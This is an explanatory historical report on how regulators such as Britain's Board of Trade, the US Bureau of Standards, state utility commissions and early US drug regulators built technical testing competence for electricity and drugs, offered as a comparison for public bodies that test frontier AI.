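# How quickly past regulators built technical competence for new general-purpose technologies

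## What technical competence is and how to time it

A general-purpose technology is one that most of an economy uses, that keeps improving, and that makes other inventions possible. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), part of the US government's statistical review of science, lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet as examples. In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) put AI in the same class as electricity because it can raise productivity in nearly every industry. They also said that the competence of government agencies needed to improve.

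Technical competence is a public agency's ability to judge a technical claim with its own staff, equipment and data. The claim may be that an electricity meter is accurate, that a drug works, or that an AI model will not help someone make a weapon. An agency without this competence can still hold hearings, grant licences and impose fines, but it has to rely on the firm or another outsider to judge technical claims.

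The makers of a new technology usually understand it years before officials do. The length of that gap has mattered in practice again since 2023, when Britain and the United States set up public bodies to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Why the regulator starts behind

Firms learn a technology by building, selling and repairing it, often for decades before anyone asks a public official to supervise them. American electrical engineers founded their institute in 1884, and the electric light companies held their first national convention a year later, but most states had no commission regulating electricity until after 1907. The Bureau of Standards' *Standards for Electric Service* (1916), a survey by the US government's measurement laboratory, reports that the larger utilities often had better precision laboratories than the commissions supervising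 them.

The product also keeps changing, so an inspector who has mastered last year's design may know little about this year's. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) finds that electricity and information technology both improved as they spread, and that the relative price of information technology fell much faster than electricity's.

Hiring early is risky because an agency has to guess which specialists it will need, but if it waits, it has to bid for them against an established industry. This is a form of the "Collingridge dilemma", which Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* sets out. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and that by then changing it is slow and expensive.

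### A law, an agency and the ability to check

Passing a law, creating an agency and becoming able to check a firm's claims are separate events, and with American steamboats they came decades apart. Robert Fulton's Clermont went up the Hudson in 1807. In April 1838 the boilers of the Moselle exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and Congress enacted its first steamboat safety law 73 days later. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, recounts that the law required federal judges to appoint inspectors who understood steamboats and had no financial interest in building them. Few people met both conditions, since anyone who knew boilers well could make money from them. Congress also didn't define a safe boiler, so each inspector decided for himself.

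In 1852, 14 years after the 1838 law, a second law gave inspectors a standard test. They had to fill the boiler with water under pressure and see whether it held. Enforcement stayed with local officials. In 1865 the Sultana, grossly overloaded and running on a badly patched boiler, blew up near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress created a central Steamboat Inspection Service, with uniform qualifications for its inspectors. The first law came 31 years after the Clermont, the standard test 45 years after and the central agency 64 years after.

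Even an old and powerful agency can take years to build technical competence. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises American stock markets, had existed since 1934 when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010. Five weeks later it published rules that required exchanges to pause trading in many large companies' shares after a 10 per cent move in five minutes. *Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes*, a collection of cases and press cuttings, includes a later report that critics thought the commission lacked the knowledge to analyse computerised trading at all. The commission was planning a new analysis office under Gregg Berman, who held a doctorate in physics. It expected a system for studying each day's trades to be fully running by the end of 2012, more than two years after the crash. A complete audit trail of orders was still several years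 away.

The legal lag is the time from a starting event to a statute or binding rule. The competence lag is the time from a starting event to a date when the agency could do something technical that it couldn't do before. Either lag can be longer. The US government opened the Bureau of Standards in 1901, six years before the wave of state commissions that would need its help with electricity.

### Four milestones

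Competence grows by degrees, and no single date marks its arrival. Four events are definite enough to look up:

1. The agency employs its first specialist, a person with the training to judge the product and the job of doing so.
2. The agency has its own testing facility in working order, such as a laboratory, a wind tunnel or a computing cluster that its staff control.
3. The agency makes its first decision resting on its own measurement.
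4. The agency is able, in law and in practice, to refuse a product before sale.

They need not come in that order, and each has borderline cases. A legislature can require the hiring of specialists by statute. New York's current law, in the New York State Senate's *Inspection of gas and electric meters*, still orders the state's utility commission to appoint meter inspectors. Such an order fixes a date, but it cannot guarantee that the people appointed are competent, as the steamboat judges discovered.

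Facilities are harder to judge. According to the Bureau of Standards, Missouri's commission was short of money in 1916 and did all its meter testing at the state university. Oregon's commission kept instruments under its own lock in a power company's fireproof vaults and ran tests in that company's meter shop. Neither commission had its own laboratory in the full sense, but both could still produce an independent measurement, meaning one designed and made by someone other than the firm whose product is being tested, and which that firm neither pays for nor chooses.

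The words "in law and in practice" in the last milestone matter because jurisdictions with similar statutes can differ in whether they have standards for applying them. By 1916 four jurisdictions (New York, Missouri, Washington State and the District of Columbia) barred utilities from installing any type of electricity meter that the commission had not approved. This was an early form of type approval, under which a firm may sell every unit of a design once the design, or samples of it, have passed a test. But only New York's two commissions had adopted specifications for judging a type. The other three jurisdictions could refuse a meter but had no published test for deciding which ones to refuse.

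Agencies reach these milestones through three channels: hiring, testing facilities and independent measurement. These are worth tracking separately because an agency can be strong in one and weak in another. A regulator with good physicists but no data from the firms, for example, cannot measure much. Some agencies pay for reviewers with a user fee, a charge on the firms they regulate, which can speed up hiring but also ties the agency's budget to the industry. Some use delegated certification, in which a firm's own employees make findings on the regulator's behalf. Those findings may carry the agency's full legal authority, but they are not independent measurements.

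A simpler measure of technical competence is the share of an agency's staff with a doctorate. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) used this as one basis for comparing US federal agencies, and placed the Securities and Exchange Commission at the 73rd percentile and the Federal Communications Commission at the 89th. It had no separate figure for the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Aviation Administration, two of the agencies whose history bears most on product testing. The measure suits the paper's purpose, which was to pick promising cases for study. It is little use for timing, because a present-day headcount doesn't show when an agency became competent and leaves out instruments and data.

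### Choosing where to start the clock

A lag is the number of years between a starting event and a milestone, and a figure that leaves out either one means very little. Common starting events are first commercial use, wide use, first serious harm, and the legal mandate that gave an agency the job.

American electricity meters show how much the measured delay depends on the starting date. The end point here is 1 July 1909, when a New York commission's first specifications for electricity meters came into force. The Bureau of Standards dates the first central power station to 1881, at Appleton in Wisconsin; other histories put it in 1882. The New York State Legislature's *The Public Service Commissions Law* (1907), which set up the commission, became law on 6 June 1907. Wide use could be dated from 1894, when Jovanovic starts the electrification era. The obvious starting point for harm is the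 series of deaths from overhead wires that led New York to shut down most of its electric lighting for a time in 1889 and 1890.

| Starting event | Date | Years to July 1909 |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial use (first central station) | 1881 or 1882 | 27 to 28 |
| First serious harm (deaths from overhead wires) | about 1889 | about 20 |
| Wide use (start of the electrification era) | 1894 | 15 |
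| Legal mandate (New York's commission law) | 1907 | 2 |

The same facts therefore give a lag of about 27 years or 2, depending on how it is timed. Someone could quote the larger number to argue that governments are hopelessly slow, or the smaller one to argue that they move quickly once told to.

Counting from first commercial use measures how long customers went without a public check of this kind, including the years in which legislators did nothing. Counting from the mandate measures only the time officials took, which is the better guide to what a government can expect after it decides to act. Harm is the starting point most likely to mislead of the four, because it has to be a harm the test addresses. A meter specification protects customers from wrong bills, not from electrocution, and the first wrong bill made no headline that would date it. The date of "wide use" depends on the threshold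 an economist chooses.

The starting date is also hard to choose for newer technologies. In the discussion attached to *Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes*, one contributor preferred to date drones from the first major military use, or from the first year in which a civilian could buy a drone for under $3,000 and adapt it for an assassination, rather than from the arrival of consumer models. Each date is defensible, and they could be years apart.

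The lag also depends on the choice of end point. New York's commission had an electrical laboratory from May 1908, eleven months after the law, so measuring to the opening of the laboratory halves the shorter lag. The 1909 specifications were a rule, and the first decision to approve or reject a meter under them could only come afterwards, so their date approximates the milestone and is probably slightly early.

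### Why counts of statutes do not settle it

Published comparisons mostly measure how long legal responses took. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a 2026 analysis, counts 23 years from the first flight to federal aviation regulation and 55 to a dedicated agency. It counts 58 years from the first telephone patent to the Federal Communications Commission, and only 4 years for nuclear power. For AI, it dates the announcement of a capability, a government's formal recognition of it, and the first binding rule. By that method, China took 8.5 months to respond to ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority acted in about 120 days, using privacy powers it already held.

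None of those intervals measures whether anyone at the agency could test the technology. Italy moved quickly because it already had a law it could use. The 4-year nuclear figure is a legal lag, and expertise was never scarce in that case, because the American government had built the technology itself and employed the people who understood it before there was any industry to regulate. The same analysis gives 33 years for the creation of an independent nuclear safety regulator. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* describes the limits of such counts. It found no agreed definition of adequate regulation, indices that mostly count laws and strategies, and no peer-reviewed study that used a consistent method to compare AI's regulatory timeline with those of earlier technologies.

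The terminology is not settled. The *Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes* use "regulatory lag" for the time between a technology becoming feasible and a government reacting to it, and "regulatory delay" for the time until a government permits something that already works. Much of the academic literature on lags is instead about how long regulated industries such as insurance and utilities take to change their prices.

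Whether a long legal lag is bad is also disputed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that law should not chase each new technology, and on that view some of the decades of lag in these tables reflect sensible restraint. That may be right about statutes, but it applies poorly to competence, because officials who cannot measure a product leave it alone by default rather than for a reason.

### Which technologies, and whose agencies

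Five technologies have a record long enough to compare with frontier AI: electricity, drugs, aviation, telephone and radio, and the internet. Only electricity and the internet appear by name on the National Science Board's list of general-purpose technologies, though some longer lists add the airplane. Drugs fit the label least well because they are thousands of separate products, each for particular conditions, and a new heart medicine does not make inventions possible in other industries the way an electric motor does. They belong in the comparison because drug regulators are the best-known example of officials blocking products before they go on sale.

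The agencies are mostly American and British, which leaves out countries that may have built competence faster or by other means. The cases are also conventional. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) also uses commercial flight and the internet, along with biotechnology, to examine how governments should regulate AI. Anderson-Samways and colleagues complain that researchers have largely picked such cases by intuition. In their own search, which covered only US agencies, the regulators of drugs, aviation and communications ranked in the top 5 per cent, but below the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Reserve. Agencies that never became competent probably left fewer records, which would make governments look somewhat quicker than they were.

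## Electricity, 1881–1935: a standards laboratory before the regulators

Britain began regulating electric light about two years after the first companies formed, when Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act in 1882. The Act put the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, in charge of licensing suppliers. That August the Board issued fourteen rules for applicants, which survive as *Statute, Great Britain. Board of Trade, August 1882*, in the Thomas A. Edison Papers. The rules covered the application process, and applicants first had to get the consent of the local authorities.

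By February 1888 the Board had granted 81 permissions under the Act, 64 to companies and 17 to local authorities, according to a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard. It granted most or all of these before it had an electrical adviser. The delay in appointing one probably did little harm, because few suppliers were building anything. A share crash in late 1882 had scared off investors, and the member of Parliament who requested the figures wanted to know why electric lighting had made so little progress.

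### The Board of Trade's adviser and laboratory

The Board's first electrical adviser was Philip Cardew, an officer in the Royal Engineers. Grace's Guide's *Philip Cardew*, a page in an online history of British industry, dates his appointment to 1889 in its chronology but to 1888 in the obituary it reprints. The army had already trained him. He had run military telegraphs, taught electricity at Chatham and invented a galvanometer, an instrument for detecting current, that won a gold medal in 1885. At the Board he held an inquiry into the lighting of London and drafted rules for the supply of power. After about ten years he left for a consulting partnership. His successor in 1899, Alexander Trotter, had manufactured dynamos, edited the trade journal The Electrician and advised the government of Cape Colony, as the Science Museum Group's *Trotter, Alexander Pelham 1857* recounts. Both men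 had learned the technology before they joined the Board, so it didn't have to wait while they trained.

The laboratory took longer to become useful. It opened in 1890, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Standards, Weights and Measures Departments*, but the Board made its own electrical standards only in 1894. An order printed in The London Gazette that August gave them legal force. The standard ampere, for instance, was the current that produced a force in a particular set of coils equal to the force of gravity on a particular platinum-iridium weight at Westminster. The Edinburgh Gazette gives the limits of accuracy as 0.01 per cent for the ohm and 0.1 per cent for the ampere and the volt.

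Manufacturers wanted to check their instruments against these standards, as German firms already could in Germany. When an MP asked about this in April 1896, the Board's president replied that the Board was still considering how to arrange it (Hansard). Private engineers had acted sooner. According to Grace's Guide's *Faraday House*, Robert Hammond, a lighting entrepreneur whose supply company had failed in 1885, opened an institution for standardising and testing meters on 1 January 1890.

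By January 1897, nearly fifteen years after the Act, the Board had approved three patterns of electricity meter, two for direct current and one for alternating current in certain London districts. The minister who gave these figures in Hansard added that the Board allowed no set margin of error, because local electric inspectors were responsible for certifying individual meters as correct. No law required anyone to retest a meter periodically. A supplier and a customer could also agree to use a meter that nobody had approved or certified.

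These were type approvals. A notice in The Gazette (1911), for example, approved the "construction and pattern" of a single product, the Hookham Two Rate Meter. The minister's 1897 answer doesn't establish whether the Board's laboratory had measured the first approved meters itself or whether Cardew had judged them from drawings and the maker's data.

The Board never took on the testing of ordinary customers' meters. A minister told the Commons that it had no power to do so (Hansard, 1907). A customer who suspected a meter was wrong could pay an electric inspector to test it. In London the county council could appoint an inspector. Elsewhere the local authority appointed the inspector if a company ran the supply, and the Board did so if the local authority ran it, which kept councils from choosing who checked their own meters. This arrangement lasted until the UK Parliament's *Electricity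 Supply (Meters) Act 1936* replaced the inspectors with meter examiners and required suppliers to maintain approved testing equipment.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which opened at the turn of the century, wasn't ready to fill the gap either. It had to turn away requests to test glow lamps, large ammeters and various alternating-current meters, mainly because it lacked the equipment, according to a yearbook in the archive of the British Geological Survey (1902). The laboratory took over the Board's electrical standards in May 1919.

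### Founding the Bureau of Standards

The American government began with even less. In 1899 its Office of Standard Weights and Measures had seven people, including a messenger and a watchman. One of them, the physicist Frank Wolff, could check direct-current voltmeters and resistance standards. The office still relied on the national laboratories of Germany and England for alternating-current instruments and standards of light. These details come from *Founding the National Bureau of Standards (1901-10)*, an official history by NIST, the Bureau's successor. It gives a generous account of the Bureau's achievements but also reports its delays openly.

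The first obstacle was recruitment. Congress had set aside $3,000 a year for a physicist to run the office, but the superintendent struggled to interest anyone well regarded in the field. Samuel Stratton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, at first declined the job, then agreed to spend a sabbatical year planning something larger. He wrote two proposals, one to enlarge the existing office and the other to create an institution covering measurement across all of physics. The Treasury chose the second, and Congress passed the law creating the institution in March 1901.

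Stratton had a model in the Reichsanstalt, the German national laboratory in Berlin. Henry Carhart, a physics professor at Michigan, had spent several months there and brought home its methods and floor plans. Seven publications printed his report. Stratton divided the work in much the same way as the Reichsanstalt, visited Berlin in 1901, and ordered instruments there and in Paris.

His most urgent hire was someone to lead electrical research, since routine testing already took up all of Wolff's time. He chose Edward Rosa, a professor at Wesleyan University who had published a dozen papers on electricity. Rosa arrived on 1 July 1901, the day the Bureau opened. The staff grew from 12 to 22 in the first year and to 58 by June 1904.

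The Bureau's staff grew faster than its capacity to make measurements. One early recruit recalled spending most of his first year in the library. In December 1901 Stratton had to announce that the Bureau could test only a limited range of instruments, and the electrical tests it offered still covered little beyond direct current. Machinery, some of it only half unpacked, filled the 15 borrowed rooms downtown until he rented a nearby house for the overflow. The main laboratory, due in January 1903, was nearly two years late, partly because teams of horses had to drag the materials up a steep dirt track. Most of the staff moved in during the autumn of 1904. The Bureau's two buildings together cost $325,000, and by then it also owned about $225,000 worth of apparatus.

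By mid-1904 Rosa's division could test any electrical measuring instrument then in commercial or laboratory use. But the Bureau still depended on Germany. It had bought its standard one-ohm resistors from the Reichsanstalt and sent them back from time to time for checking.

### Lamps for government offices

The Bureau's first notable evaluation of a commercial electrical product was of light bulbs. The government was buying about a million a year, and they were burning out quickly. In 1904 one purchasing agency sent a recent shipment to the Bureau, which rejected three-quarters of the bulbs because they met neither the government's simple specification nor the manufacturer's own standards.

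The Bureau had also asked several manufacturers for carefully rated samples of their 16-candlepower lamps. These agreed fairly closely, ranging from 15.4 to 17.6 candlepower and averaging about 3 per cent too bright. When the Bureau later tested lamps from ordinary production, it found wide variation, so the manufacturers' samples alone would have given it much too favorable a view of the industry.

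The Bureau could reject these lamps because the government was the customer, but it had no authority over what anyone else bought. Its testing still had some effect on the wider market, since word of a failed government contract spread and the manufacturer could lose other business. Carhart observed in 1911 that the government bought only about 1 per cent of incandescent lamps, but he thought the tests had raised the quality of the rest. NIST gives no measurements of lamp quality before and after the tests, so the size of that effect is unknown. The Bureau also wanted Congress to require its certificate on all weighing and measuring apparatus sold in the country, but Congress did not do so.

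The Bureau did about 16,500 tests in 1905 and almost 50,000 in 1910, while the government's share of them rose from 26 to 70 per cent. Stratton warned Congress that too much routine testing would make the laboratory second-rate, because its staff would have no time to develop new methods of measurement. Research on such methods later led the Bureau to work on radio and aircraft engines.

### The state commissions from 1907

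American states, rather than the federal government, regulated the companies that sold electricity. Massachusetts had the oldest commission of this kind, and a wave of others followed from 1907. Wisconsin's law shows why they came then. Ranney's *Taming the jungle of public utilities*, a short legal history, traces the law to public anger at a Milwaukee streetcar and lighting company that had raised fares during the depression of the 1890s. The utilities eventually backed state regulation because they feared worse treatment from the cities. Legislators asked John Commons, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to draft the law. It offered each company a near-monopoly in its area in return for state control of its prices, and almost all the companies accepted.

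The Wisconsin Legislature's *Chapter 499* (1907) put the state's existing railroad commission in charge of regulating utilities. It required the commission to set standards for voltage and meter accuracy, and to arrange for testing any device that measured a utility's product. The commission could buy its own instruments, enter a company's premises and set up equipment there. Any customer could have a meter tested for a fee, which the company had to repay if the meter was wrong in the company's favour. The commission issued its first gas and electric service rules in 1908.

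By 1916 the laboratory staff of New York's First District commission, which covered New York City, were checking meters in response to complaints, testing new meter types for approval and certifying the lighting companies' permanent standards every month. They also measured the lighting in railway cars and the conductivity of subway rails.

When the Bureau of Standards surveyed the states in 1916, 33 states and the District of Columbia had laws regulating electric service to some degree, and 16 states and the District had adopted service rules. Fewer had their own equipment to enforce such rules. Maryland and both of New York's commissions ran their own laboratories. The one in New York's Second District had apparatus worth $8,319 in 1913. Connecticut, Massachusetts, Missouri, New Jersey and Wisconsin relied on a college or university for laboratory space or to check their instruments. Illinois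 had ordered equipment that had not yet arrived. Pennsylvania's commission had two professors write its rules.

Commissions with the same facts could still reach opposite conclusions, as they did over the ampere-hour meter. The meter was cheap, and large numbers were working well in England, France and Germany. But it recorded only the current a customer drew and assumed a constant voltage, so when the voltage sagged, the customer paid for energy that never arrived. In 1911 Wisconsin allowed companies to use one version of the meter if they took voltage records at least every three months and corrected every bill. In 1913 New York's Second District ordered companies to stop using ampere-hour meters within two years, then explained in 1914 that it might still approve a thoroughly satisfactory one. Both commissions understood the fault but disagreed about whether a company could be trusted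 to correct for it.

Safety received less attention than billing. Many commissions did little more than collect accident reports, and several told the Bureau that they had issued no safety rules. A private body, Underwriters Laboratories, did some of the safety testing of equipment. The engineer William Merrill founded it in Chicago in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, and it was testing electrical goods for fire risk seven years before Congress created the Bureau, though it had no legal power to stop a sale.

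### How to approve a type of meter

New York's two commissions had different specifications for approving electric meters, and both differed from the industry's code. In 1916, after consulting the commissions, the manufacturers and the utilities' joint meter committee, the Bureau of Standards proposed a common test that any state could adopt. The proposal is an unusually complete record of how a public agency of that period meant to judge a product that the manufacturer understood better than the agency did.

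A utility or municipality that wanted to use a new type of meter applied and sent ten meters, chosen to represent every size in the range, with spares where practical. The commission replaced any damaged in transit. The manufacturer or the applicant could send someone to adjust the meters, using only methods practical in ordinary service and without altering their structure. If nobody came, the commission's tester made the adjustments.

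The firm formally handed over the meters once its representative declared them ready or the commission's tester decided the firm had had enough time. After that, its staff could watch the tests but could not touch or readjust the meters. The meters ran at a tenth of their rated load for one to two hours, and the official tests began the same day. This procedure gave the firm a fair chance to show its product at its best, but prevented it from correcting problems as they appeared.

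Accuracy came first. The table gives the largest error the Bureau proposed to allow, as a percentage of the true reading, at different percentages of the meter's rated current.

| Share of rated current | Direct-current meter | Single-phase alternating-current meter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 150% | 2.0 | 3.0 |

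The tester then checked how a meter that was accurate on the bench might go wrong in a house. He varied the voltage by 10 per cent in either direction, raised the temperature by about 20°C and exposed a meter to a magnetic field. He sent three surges of ten times the rated current through each meter, each lasting about two seconds, and then measured it again. He also checked for "creep", in which the moving part keeps turning while the customer is using no electricity. A direct-current meter went through seven tests in all, a single-phase meter nine and the more complicated polyphase type eleven.

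The rules for rejection allowed for error on both sides. A meter failed an item only if it missed the limit by more than a quarter of one per cent, to cover mistakes in the commission's own standards and observations. A direct-current meter at full load therefore failed when its error passed 2.25 per cent rather than 2. With ten samples, the commission would reject the type in any of these cases:

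- three of the meters needed replacing because of physical defects that appeared during the tests;
- more than three meters failed the same item;
- any single meter failed more than five items;
- the failures came to more than 20 in total.

If three meters failed in each of six items of the test, making 18 failures, the type could still pass if different meters failed each time, but it would fail if the same three meters failed all six. A type could therefore be rejected for a bad design or for a few badly built units, but not for small, scattered faults. If a firm sent fewer than ten meters, a single failure was enough for rejection, although the firm could ask for a repeat test with ten.

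After approval, the utility had to report every design change, and the commission decided whether the change needed a new test.

The test, which was only a proposal in 1916, had weaknesses. The Bureau set the limits wide enough to pass every type that was already giving good service, and acknowledged that new meters were well within many of those limits. It also didn't require the commission to pick the ten samples itself, so a firm could send its best, as the lamp makers had done.

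### Who was checking whom

The industry had supplied much of the knowledge in these rules. The New York specifications drew largely on a meter code that a private laboratory, the Electrical Testing Laboratories, had prepared for the two main associations of electric companies. The utilities' committee published the code in 1910, after New York's first specifications had come into force, so its influence is clearest in the 1911 and 1913 versions. A regulator that borrows an industry's test can still apply it independently, but it cannot easily notice a fault that the industry left out of the code.

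The same dependence showed up in the laboratories. Larger utilities often had better equipment than the commissions, so the Bureau of Standards advised commissions to inspect and approve those companies' methods and apparatus rather than try to outdo them. Smaller utilities needed minimum equipment rules and engineering advice from the commission. In the District of Columbia, the commission took its portable instruments to the Potomac Electric Power Company's laboratory every month to compare them with the company's own. That alone would have been a poor check on the company, but the Bureau also tested the commission's instruments frequently. It had also calibrated New Jersey's main wattmeter and certified the standards that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used on behalf of the Massachusetts commission. A small state agency could therefore trace its readings to a public laboratory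 with no stake in the company's bills.

### The Federal Power Commission and the milestone dates

Congress created the Federal Power Commission in 1920 to license hydroelectric dams on navigable rivers and public land. Its members were three cabinet secretaries with other departments to run, and it relied on staff borrowed from those departments. The borrowed engineers may have been capable, but their careers depended on their home departments. Ten years later, in 1930, Congress replaced the secretaries with five full-time commissioners and let them hire their own staff. In 1935 it gave the commission authority over interstate wholesale electricity.

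The table below lists the dates for the three agencies with the fullest records. Each lag starts from the law named at the head of the column.

| Milestone | Board of Trade (1882 Act) | Bureau of Standards (March 1901 law) | New York First District commission (June 1907 law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 1888 or 1889: 6 to 7 years | Already employed: Wolff, from 1897 | By May 1908: under 1 year |
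| Own testing facility | 1890: 8 years | 1904: 3 years | May 1908: 11 months |
| First decision on its own measurement | Uncertain; possibly by January 1897 | 1904, rejected lamps: 3 years | After July 1909: 2 years or more |
| Able to refuse a product | By January 1897: within 15 years, unless the customer agreed to the meter | Only for government purchases | July 1909: 2 years |

The Bureau first had a facility for full electrical testing in 1904, though it had already inherited a little direct-current equipment. Wisconsin's commission had service rules within a year of its law but still had no laboratory of its own in 1916.

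New York was by far the fastest if we count from the passage of the law. If we count from about 1881, when companies in both countries first sold electricity to the public, Britain was faster. The Board of Trade had a laboratory after 9 years, and the New York commission had one after 27. Britain legislated before the electrical units were settled, so its officials had to wait for standards and reliable instruments. New York's officials started after other people had done that work. The Bureau, the universities and the industry's engineers all deserve some of the credit, but the record is not enough to separate their contributions. A national laboratory also did not guarantee a capable regulator. When the Federal Power Commission began, the Bureau was already 19 years old and in the same city, but Congress still left the commission without a staff of its own for a decade.

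## Drugs, 1902–1992: from chemical analysis to judging clinical trials

American drug regulation began when Congress gave regulatory work to two existing government laboratories. One studied infectious diseases and took charge of vaccines in 1902. The other analysed food and drugs for the Department of Agriculture and grew into the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Over the next sixty years, the regulators had to learn chemistry to find out what a medicine contained, then toxicology to find out whether it was poisonous, and then the methods of clinical trials to find out whether it worked.

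### Vaccines and antitoxins

In 1901, St Louis was making diphtheria antitoxin from the blood of a horse that caught tetanus. Some of the contaminated serum reached doctors by mistake, and 13 children died. In July 1902, Congress passed the Biologics Control Act, which put the Hygienic Laboratory, a research laboratory of the federal public health service, in charge of vaccines, antitoxins and similar products. The laboratory later became the National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to a history by the NIH, the Act made the laboratory a regulator four years before the better-known food and drugs law of 1906.

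The laboratory's scientists already knew the products. Joseph Kinyoun, the medical officer who founded it in 1887, had learned to make diphtheria antitoxin at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. In 1895 he advised that competent and disinterested people should make and test any serum intended for sale. The first regulations took effect on 21 August 1903, nearly 14 months after the Act. They required producers to admit inspectors and hold an annual licence, which the government could suspend or revoke. By 1904, according to FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002), the laboratory had inspected and licensed 13 establishments, and it tested their products every month for purity and potency. New York's electricity commission took two years to reach a similar stage with meters.

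Antitoxin was also a fairly easy product to judge. A scientist could inject a sample into an animal, see how much toxin it neutralised, and compare the result with that of a reference serum that the German scientist Paul Ehrlich had prepared in 1897. In 1934 the laboratory began licensing new biological products only if there was evidence that they worked. Congress didn't require such evidence for ordinary drugs until 1962.

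### What a chemist could find out

Harvey Wiley, chief chemist of the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry, announced a new drug laboratory in 1902. To run it he hired Lyman Kebler, chief chemist at the drug firm Smith Kline and French and a recognised expert in detecting adulterated drugs. Kebler started work in March 1903. The FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research* describes him as more or less a one-man bureau with half a desk. One of his first investigations found that the Bureau's own chemical reagents were impure.

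The Pure Food and Drugs Act followed in 1906 and banned interstate trade in adulterated and mislabelled drugs. By 1908 Kebler oversaw four laboratories. In 1909 and 1910 the enforcement laboratory examined over 900 American samples and about 1,000 imported ones, and recommended prosecution over 115 of them, about 6 per cent.

Chemists could show that a powder contained a narcotic the label left out, or that chloroform had decomposed in its tin. They couldn't tell from a chemical analysis whether a correctly labelled medicine was safe, and the Act didn't require medicines to be safe or to work. In 1910 the Bureau took the makers of "Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer" to court over false claims on the label. The product was worthless, but the judge ruled that the Act did not cover claims about effectiveness. Congress amended the Act in 1912 to cover them, but the Bureau had to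 prove both that a claim was false and that the seller intended to deceive.

The Bureau needed a doctor to pursue those cases, so it borrowed M. W. Glover from the Public Health Service. He took charge of a unit on fraudulent drug labels in 1916 and later headed a separate office. When the Public Health Service recalled him in 1923, the Bureau abolished the office. The Federal Power Commission relied on borrowed engineers in the same years and faced the same risk of losing them.

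Sometimes the regulators understood the danger but had no power to act. In 1934 they investigated diet products containing dinitrophenol, a chemical that raises the body's metabolic rate to dangerous levels and had already killed and injured many people. The agency, by then called the Food and Drug Administration, could not seize the products because selling a dangerous drug was legal, so it posted warnings instead.

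### Elixir Sulfanilamide

The Bureau moved into toxicology gradually. It had opened a laboratory for testing drugs on animals by 1908, but much of the laboratory's early work was on caffeine, which interested Wiley. In 1935 the FDA made pharmacology a separate office, mainly because food manufacturers were raising more and more questions about poisons and impurities. Its head, Erwin Nelson, was a consultant who kept his post at the University of Michigan. He recruited staff that spring. In an oral history published by the FDA, one scientist recalled hearing about the openings while working on reproductive hormones for the drug company Upjohn, then interviewing with Nelson.

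Two years later the new office faced a mass poisoning. Sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, worked well as a tablet or powder, but customers in the southern states wanted a liquid. In 1937 the chief chemist of the S. E. Massengill Company in Tennessee found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was toxic before the company sent out 633 shipments. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

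The American Medical Association identified the cause before the FDA did. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, an article for the FDA's magazine, recounts that doctors in Tulsa reported the deaths to the association on 11 October and that its laboratory isolated the poison. The FDA heard of the deaths three days after the doctors' report, from a doctor in New York.

The agency turned to a university for the animal experiments. Frances Kelsey, then a graduate student at the University of Chicago, recalled in a memoir published by the FDA that the agency lacked the scientific staff and laboratories to find the culprit, and telephoned her professor, Eugene Geiling, for help. He gave separate groups of rats sulfanilamide alone, diethylene glycol alone, the flavouring alone, the commercial product, a laboratory-made mixture of sulfanilamide and diethylene glycol, or a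 harmless liquid. Kelsey monitored the rats' urine. In every group given diethylene glycol, the urine turned red, dwindled and stopped, and the rats died.

Her account is a student's view from Chicago and may understate what the agency's own pharmacologists did. Retired members of that office discussed the elixir at some length when the FDA (1980) recorded their memories. Still, it is fairly clear that the agency couldn't have handled the toxicology alone.

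Nearly all of the FDA's field force of 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, using sales slips and prescriptions with notes such as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". They and local officials recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. The only legal ground for seizing the drug was its name, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to recover it.

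The agency had foreseen some of the danger. It surveyed sulfanilamide manufacturers in the summer of 1937 and drafted an outline for regulating the drug, according to *Sulfanilamide and the Food Drug and Cosmetic Act*, from the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy, but the poisonings came first. Canada had better luck with diethylene glycol, the solvent in the elixir. At about that time, a Canadian firm asked its government for permission to use the chemical in vanilla extract. According to Kelsey, government pharmacologists replied that they knew nothing about its toxicity and wanted to look into it. The firm withdrew the request after news of the elixir arrived. The Canadian government could refuse permission and had scientists who knew what to ask, and it didn't need to run an experiment.

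### The sixty-day clock

President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. A company now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The three parts of the application covered how the company made the drug and kept it pure, what the drug did to animals, and what doctors had seen in patients. A typical animal study looked for the "LD50", the single dose that killed half of a large group. This was a more reliable measure than the dose that killed every animal, which a few resistant animals always skewed.

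If the agency did not object within sixty days, the application took effect automatically and the company could start selling. Reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, but Kelsey understood that at least one application had still taken effect because nobody answered it in time.

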